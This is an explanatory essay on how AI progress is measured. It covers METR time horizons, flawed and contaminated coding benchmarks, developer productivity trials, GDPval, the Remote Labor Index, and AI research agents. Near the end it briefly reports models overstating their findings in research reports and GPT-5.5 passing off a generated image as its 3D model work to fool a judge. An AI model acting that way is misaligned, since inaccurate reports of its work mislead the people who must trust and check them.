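According to METR's note, the choice of tasks is the biggest source of uncertainty, larger than any choice of curve. About 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, so each range of lengths contains a limited number. The tasks also belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. Repeating a task adds less information than it seems to. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

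*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) prompted a debate about how the mix of tasks could distort METR's chart. If a few kinds of task dominate one range of lengths, a model that gets good at them will gain a much longer horizon without improving much at anything else. A developer could cause this deliberately or by training for the work its customers want, since METR's tasks cover many of the skills that AI companies are trying hardest to improve.

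About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five machine learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had already mastered one of these five. On the other four, its success rates ranged from 0% to 50%, while Opus 4.6's ranged from 86% to 100%. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40% but changed most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster. METR therefore thinks the high scores reflect real ability and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a time horizon. That would support the critics' main point, because one strength accounted for much of the model's horizon.

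Several corrections can also apply at once. METR's results for Opus 4.6 were:

| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Without public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Without public tasks and adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The lowest figure is less than half the highest, but it is still roughly at the bottom of METR's published 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of task families, tasks and attempts from its own data and refitting the curve each time. This reasonably addresses the worry that a few tasks have too much influence, as long as people read the interval and not just the point estimate. It cannot show how the results would change with kinds of task that METR never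 included.

### Evidence from other tasks

In response to that problem, METR points to similar exponential growth it found in other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calculates horizons from other benchmarks, but its main analysis excludes those where the time a task takes humans barely predicted AI success. A benchmark was excluded if, for more than half the models, doubling the human time raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. On METR's original tasks, doubling the human time raises those odds by about 82%, based on the average slope.

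The rule is sensible, because a time horizon means little when longer tasks are hardly more difficult. But it also means the agreement comes only from fields where the method works. METR found that human time was a poor guide to difficulty on video-understanding tasks, and according to Nguyen and Fithian, a 2026 study found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work.

*WeirdML time horizons* reports that time horizons on a separate benchmark doubled about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026. The benchmark uses different tasks, but a language model estimated how long they would take people, so the result is a better check on the choice of tasks than on the human timings.

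Nathan Witkin, who wrote Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), does not accept that such results confirm the trend. In a reply to a reader on Transformer, Witkin argued that the other benchmarks share METR's faults: many rely on guessed human times, their tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them. If so, several benchmarks could agree and still all exaggerate progress in ordinary work. This is a strong objection to using the trend to predict when AI will replace employees, but a weaker one to the claim that models are rapidly getting better at well-defined software tasks, since training for such tasks is one way of getting better at them.

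Data from inside AI companies could help settle the matter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that METR-style 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's published figures for its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's. It also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict.

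These ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam estimated the models' horizons from a general index of AI ability rather than using METR measurements. The comparison also relies on the 80% horizon, which is very sensitive to failures on short tasks. If a fifth of the short jobs that employees assigned were impossible or too vague to complete, even a perfect agent would have no meaningful 80% horizon. But only an enormous error could account for the whole of a 33-fold gap.

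### The growth rate and the newest horizon

METR's tasks are much better evidence for the long-run growth rate of time horizons than for the latest horizon. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about 14.4 times in seven years, or once every 5.8 months. Replacing the 12 hours with the lowest figure in the table, 5 hours 20 minutes, gives 13.2 doublings, or one every 6.4 months. This cuts the latest horizon by more than half but changes the doubling time by less than a tenth.

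Recent acceleration is less certain. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025. Horizons doubled every 3.9 months if they reached 12 hours ten months later, but every seven months if they reached 5 hours 20 minutes. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, and one fitted to all recent models would change less. Still, noisy task lengths, the regularisation mistake and Opus 4.6's strength on a few public tasks all made recent growth look faster. AISI also found faster growth on its own hacking tasks, so progress has probably sped up since 2024, but METR's data alone do not establish by how much.

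Forecasts also depend on which curve is fitted to the past trend. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. It has seen no sign of a slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. But when Moss fitted four reasonable models to METR's later data, they matched the past about equally well and gave very different forecasts.

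The newest model's exact time horizon is too uncertain to rely on much. GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours depends on tasks whose human times are estimates. If those estimates were all too high or all too low by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler tested, the true figure could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92, before allowing for error in the fitted curve or the choice of tasks. Comparing two models on the same tasks is safer, and so is counting the tasks a model solves. Cotra notes that METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four of them reliably. That count shows ability on day-long tasks without depending on a fitted curve.

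Even with better human timings, time horizons might not work well as a measure for much longer tasks. Cotra points out that debugging one program is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project can usually be split into smaller jobs. An agent that could reliably do two-week tasks might therefore complete much longer projects by dividing them up, although planning the division could take a person months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring such projects by how long a large team would need, because that time better reflects the work that can't be divided.

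## Coding benchmarks and the real output of programmers

Most coding benchmarks count a task as solved when the code passes an automatic check. At work, someone also has to accept the code, merge it with everyone else's and release it to people who want it. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the best models went from solving about half of the best-known coding benchmark to nearly all of it. Over roughly the same period, programmers using AI wrote far more code but released only moderately more software.

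### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, people report bugs or request features in "issues". A programmer responds to an issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version.

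Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue that somebody has already fixed. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from just before the fix, and has to write its own change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the change must pass every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second pass both before and after the fix, and check that the change has not broken anything else.

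The tests for each SWE-bench task come from the original pull request. They were written to check one particular solution, so they can reject a different one that works equally well. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept the 500 that seemed fair. This smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard part of new model announcements.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

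In early 2025, the best models solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, according to METR (2026). By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

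In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. A model could pass one of these tasks only if it happened to name a new function `get_annotation`, because the hidden tests required that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. For example, one pull request had fixed three problems in a mathematics library, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one.

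The engineers considered 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks faulty, or 16%. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 84% without cheating. R&D World (2026) lists a June score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which means the model failed only 25 tasks and passed at least 57 of the 82.

Some of the faults may be less serious than the engineers thought. Epoch AI put the share of flawed tasks at only 5% to 10%, and a good model can sometimes guess a function's name from the surrounding code. But contamination probably helped models too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included an unstated setting that the tests required, along with the later software version that introduced it.

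OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and Google's model sometimes needed only a task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI checked the most serious cases for leaks. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, though it can't show how much this raised their scores.

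OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while AI agents working with a researcher identified 200.

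The best score was again higher than the share of sound tasks, which was about 70%. This time, that was partly because some tests were too lenient. The engineers thought that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. The earlier audit was unlikely to find this fault, because it covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail. Still, every model faced the same faulty tests, so they can't explain a rise of 57 points, though contamination might explain some of it.

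### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can pass every test and still be badly organised, so METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the hidden tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes without being told which changes came from people. They accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47 years earlier. METR used this figure as its human baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model whose solutions maintainers would merge for 34% of the tasks received an adjusted score of 50%.

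After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which a little more work could correct. Others broke something else or did not fix the original problem.

The models were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and could not respond to criticism, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. But they also benefited from METR telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which projects normally require. The human baseline is imprecise because it rests on only 47 fixes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

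METR also looked for good code that the tests had wrongly rejected, and found it in only one of 27 tasks. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks, though the sample was small and code that fails an unfair test can also be bad.

These results don't mean that models can't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and its main improvement over its predecessor was in code quality. METR saw some signs that models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the automatic one, but the difference was no longer clear when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. The original fixes averaged only about 17 changed lines, and a larger change would give a reviewer more to object to.

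### The tests in use now

Newer benchmarks are designed to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how more than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would merge. The current version has 132 unpublished tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a change that fails any essential check scores zero, and one that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%. Agents can use the internet, but they score zero if they look up the real solution.

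Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these scores for FrontierCode and another recent benchmark, FrontierSWE:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% |

Anthropic's comparison leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, so the top row may not be the highest score a public model could achieve. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, but an acceptable change can score as little as 70%, so between 49% and 70% of its attempts passed every essential check. Its score is therefore not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. Comparing Fable 5.2 with an expert would require knowing how often experienced contributors pass on their first attempt. That rate is unlikely to be 100%, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third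 of the human code they saw.

Other current benchmarks test different parts of the job. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, including system administration and scientific computing. SWE-Atlas-QnA asks 124 questions about how existing code works. A model's ranking can change from one test to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 56% for GPT-6 Astra and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Astra scored 68% and Sol 72%. The DeepSWE gap amounts to about five of its 113 tasks and could easily be chance. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's own figure for Astra on DeepSWE was 74.1%, so the choice of settings may matter more than the choice between these two models.

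Coding benchmarks do not last long. Artificial Analysis launched its index of coding agents in May 2026 with a version of SWE-Bench Pro. It replaced that test with DeepSWE in June, then FrontierCode 1.1 in October and FrontierCode 2.0 in November. Each replacement kept the test difficult but made progress harder to measure over even a single year.

### METR's randomised trials

A benchmark measures what a model does alone, while most programmers use AI as a tool. To find out how much it helps them, METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, whom it paid $150 an hour. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between developers could not bias the result.

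In METR's original study, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, according to its follow-up (METR, 2026). The study covered 246 tasks, according to a participant writing on domenic.me, who worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Someone who already knows such a large program well may spend more time explaining a problem to an AI and correcting its work than they would fixing the problem themselves.

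The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new ones, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

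METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it less attractive for developers to spend half their time working without AI.

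Keeping even a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to nine and a half hours each and the other three to one hour each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 69.5. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial, the measured saving falls from about 30% to 5%.

Nobody knows how large the hidden benefit was. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gets an overall speed-up of about 20% by deliberately choosing assumptions that favour AI, and the figure is not meant as a best guess. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

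One alternative is to ask people. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. For March 2025, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial, which was under way at that time, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The trial involved a different group of people, but it also showed that developers' own estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable. METR's staff, who knew this, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

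### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records avoid some of these problems because they cover everyone's work and do not depend on memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI.

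The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The announcement itself made little difference. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. He et al. compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and attributed a factor of about 1.5 to each person's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. Some of that could also be due to AI, for instance to better models, so the total effect lies between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

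The increase in pull requests does not seem to come mainly from developers inflating a number the company rewarded. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would tend to shrink it. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The AI was not especially expensive. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request, which is less than the cost of 20 minutes of a median US developer's time.

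The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but it is weak evidence that the code was as good as before, because people were checking it less. The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviewers covered 84% by the end. Developers won't reverse a change because of a flaw nobody has noticed, and code that is merely hard to maintain may not cause trouble until years later.

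The company was an unusually favourable place to use AI, with many new projects and no limit on spending. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code the company had started since 2022. In older code, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also used existing projects that the developers knew well.

### From lines of code to finished software

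A pull request is an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to the release of new versions. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year may have been using it privately.

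They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools. The first completes code as the programmer types, the second edits it alongside the programmer, and the third works alone until a task is done. Developers record their work in commits, which are small bundles of related changes. The first generation raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding the second brought the increase to 140%, and all three together brought it to 180%. The effect shrank at each later stage:

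| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, but neither step can fully rule out this possibility. However, busy projects would not explain well why the effect is smaller for releases than for commits, since they should raise both.

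### How all of these results can be true

Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. Even if that is accurate, they may finish only modestly more software, because writing code is only part of the work.

Suppose a new version of a program takes a team 100 hours. The team spends 40 of them writing code and 60 on everything else: deciding what to build, reviewing changes, fitting them together, testing the result and releasing it. AI makes the writing ten times faster, so it takes 4 hours instead of 40. The new version now takes 64 hours, a fall of only 36%. In general, if a stage takes a share s of the work and becomes k times faster, the new total as a fraction of the old one is

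(1 − s) + s/k

With s = 0.4 and k = 10, this is 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64. The team can produce 100/64, or about 1.56, times as many versions in the same time. Even if writing code took no time, the other 60 hours would remain, so the team could produce at most 1.67 times its old output. By the same formula, the 30% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found would fit a tenfold speed-up in a stage that takes about 26% of the work.

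The calculation assumes that the other stages take as long as before, which may be too optimistic. If AI only halved the writing time, but the team spent 39 extra hours giving it instructions, waiting for it and correcting its mistakes, the version would take 119 hours. That is a 19% slowdown, like the one in METR's first trial, even though AI sped up the writing.

The studies also measured different things. METR timed individual tasks, while He and colleagues counted how many changes each developer produced in a month. At the company they studied, AI-written changes took about 22% longer to get from the first commit to the end of review than other changes of similar size. Developers could still produce twice as many changes because they could have several in progress at once. AI tools also improved between the studies. The developers in METR's first trial used AI from early 2025, while the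 company reached its target in April 2026.

Code review is the obvious bottleneck, as it was for the volunteers who had to handle large numbers of AI-found vulnerabilities. AI can speed up review too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and that between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. But 89% also checked whether AI comments were valid, which took up some of the time saved.

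If AI also made half of the team's other 60 hours of work ten times faster, the new version would take 4 + 3 + 30 = 37 hours, and the team could produce 2.7 times as many versions as before. The limit on output therefore depends on how much work people still have to do, and that limit could rise quickly if companies came to trust AI with review. He and his colleagues found one company already moving in that direction, though partly because its reviewers could not keep up.

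Demand for software is harder to speed up. Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where users are already waiting and faster programming might bring benefits sooner.

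## Tests on other professional work and on research

A computer can check much of a programmer's work by running it, but a person has to judge most other professional work, such as a report, a drawing or a price quotation. On such work, AI models have beaten professionals in one large test and failed most of the tasks in another. The results in research are just as mixed. In 2026 AI proved famous mathematical conjectures, but well-funded agents could not write an acceptable paper on either of two ordinary questions about AI.

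### Single tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. People in these occupations work mostly on a computer and together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product made by a professional. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation as a spreadsheet. The tasks take professionals seven hours on average.

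OpenAI scores models on 220 of these tasks. An expert in the same occupation sees the model's product and the professional's without labels, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score by February 2026 was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. The model won 60% of comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each score 57%, so the model was well past equality.

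The graders' preferences are only a rough guide to quality, though. Two experts judging the same pair agreed just 71% of the time. Graders could sometimes tell which work was the AI's, because OpenAI's models tended to use long dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned itself by name. Brand and Burnham also point out that nobody knows whether the graders judged the work as paying customers would or were swayed by appearance. Counting wins also treats a narrow loss the same as a ruinous mistake, so an AI could win most comparisons and still be a liability if some of its other work contained invented figures.

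GDPval also leaves out part of the work. Employees often have to find out what the customer wants and which files matter, but GDPval's requests contain all the necessary information. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), developed by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on complete projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 550 projects and kept 240. The 240 projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, but half took 11.5 hours or less. The median price was $200. One project is to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds from photographs. Another is to arrange *Singing in the Rain* for a particular group of instruments.

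Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. These were mostly cheaper projects and made up 1.2% of the total value. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

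Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Because nearly all the work failed, judges could agree about this often by chance. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time.

The scores have since risen quickly. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives these results for successive Anthropic models, the last two from July 2026:

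| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, based on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) notes that the score would still have been 14.6% if the model had failed all 22 missing projects, so the interruption made little difference. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

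Better testing conditions account for some of the rise. The first agents had one hour per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July, agents had 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. But Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%, so newer models and the second agent are probably responsible for much of the improvement since then.

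With acceptable results on only 15.8% of projects, an agent is not yet a cheap replacement for a freelancer. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it had always spent that much, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, plus the cost of having someone pick out the acceptable ones, compared with an average freelance price of $633. It actually spent less, because most projects did not reach the cap. A client who knew in advance which projects the model could do would pay much less per acceptable result.

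### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at a very high reasoning setting, and no more than 2.5% on the RLI at lower ones. The settings cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, helps to narrow down the reasons. Brand and Burnham compared all three in February 2026:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
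| Typical work | Research, writing, spreadsheets | Banking, consulting, corporate law | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judged by | Experts, against a professional's work | An AI, against a list of required facts | People, against a freelancer's work |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length alone does not explain the differences in scores between the benchmarks, since APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but only the middle score. Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took freelancers longer. A model may take minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours, but it can fail to transcribe a short piece of music. The time horizon therefore does not help predict success on these projects, although it works fairly well for programming.

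The kind of product matters more. Models handle text much better than images, sound and video, and GDPval's products are mostly documents and spreadsheets. The RLI agents also lacked Photoshop and other standard design programs, which do not run on the test's Linux computers. APEX-Agents is hard because it hides the useful files among irrelevant ones and because its designers revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

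The work each test excludes also affects its score. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that judges could not inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming, which is one of AI's strengths. The RLI therefore probably understates what AI can do across remote work as a whole, although it also omits projects that involve dealing with a client. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialised software or talking to people, so GDPval probably overstates what AI can do across office work.

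Brand and Burnham expect that as scores rise, people will spend more of their day delegating work and checking it, as programmers now do, without losing the whole job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) is more sceptical, and calls the use of benchmarks to predict job automation "fundamentally flawed", with GDPval as its main example. This seems a fair warning about whole occupations, but too harsh on GDPval's results for isolated tasks.

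### Similar growth from very different starting points

In July 2025, METR used existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons in several fields. For programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or a few minutes at most. They were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind.

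Tesla's self-driving software improved far more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. A field whose horizon is 50 times shorter than that of the leading fields needs 5.6 doublings to reach their current level. This would take just under two years at one doubling every four months, but more than nine years at the self-driving rate.

The lengths of the time horizons are much less certain than their growth. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The short horizon for computer use may also reflect one narrow weakness. For one of the two benchmarks used to estimate it, the designers attributed three-quarters of the failures they examined to misplaced mouse clicks. Fixing this could suddenly lengthen the horizon without improving the model's planning.

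METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but its choice of fields favours AI. Researchers build benchmarks for work that is easy to score, which is also easy to train models on. Hardly any of the benchmarks test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Agents as AI researchers

AI research combines programming, which models do well, with deciding what to investigate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested both by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model trained on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents could not look up the answers, and authors who had spent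 months on the same questions graded the results.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days with $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the engineering. Most of the study's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

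The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, then dropped them after small tests on unsuitable data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other abandoned six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked to design could not work. The paper's reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

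More time would probably not have helped, as both agents left over half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly identified the main faults, but the agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's own scaffold, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The study has no human baseline, since nobody gave a researcher the same six days. A good researcher might also have failed to write a publishable paper in that time, but would probably not have stopped with most of the budget left and the central objection unanswered.

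Other AI systems have had papers accepted after ordinary peer review, including one at a 2025 workshop, but acceptance is weaker evidence than it seems. A developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

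Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models, given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their reports. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They already knew about that method, so their results are weak evidence of inventiveness.

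The AI company Prime Intellect found a similar limit in a research task with quick, measurable feedback. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The best results came from combining techniques similar to those in published work. Such combinations can be very effective. Kirgis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Prime Intellect's agents beat the human baseline for training a small language model quickly.

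### Mathematical proofs and the value of a reliable check

In mathematics, AI did far more than recombine known methods in 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year.

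A computer can completely check a proof written in a language such as Lean, but it can't do the same for a research paper. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean the next day.

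A reliable automatic check makes even a very unreliable model useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 independent attempts. Over 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and the checker will discard the failures. Now suppose the model writes one good research paper in 1,000, and an automatic reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones. The reviewer will accept about 50 bad papers for each good one, and a person will have to read them all.

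The Remote Labor Index shows how poor an AI reviewer can be. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human decisions on older models overall, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of its acceptances were wrong. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator instead of a view of its crude 3D model. An AI judge that cannot reliably operate the 3D software will miss this substitution.

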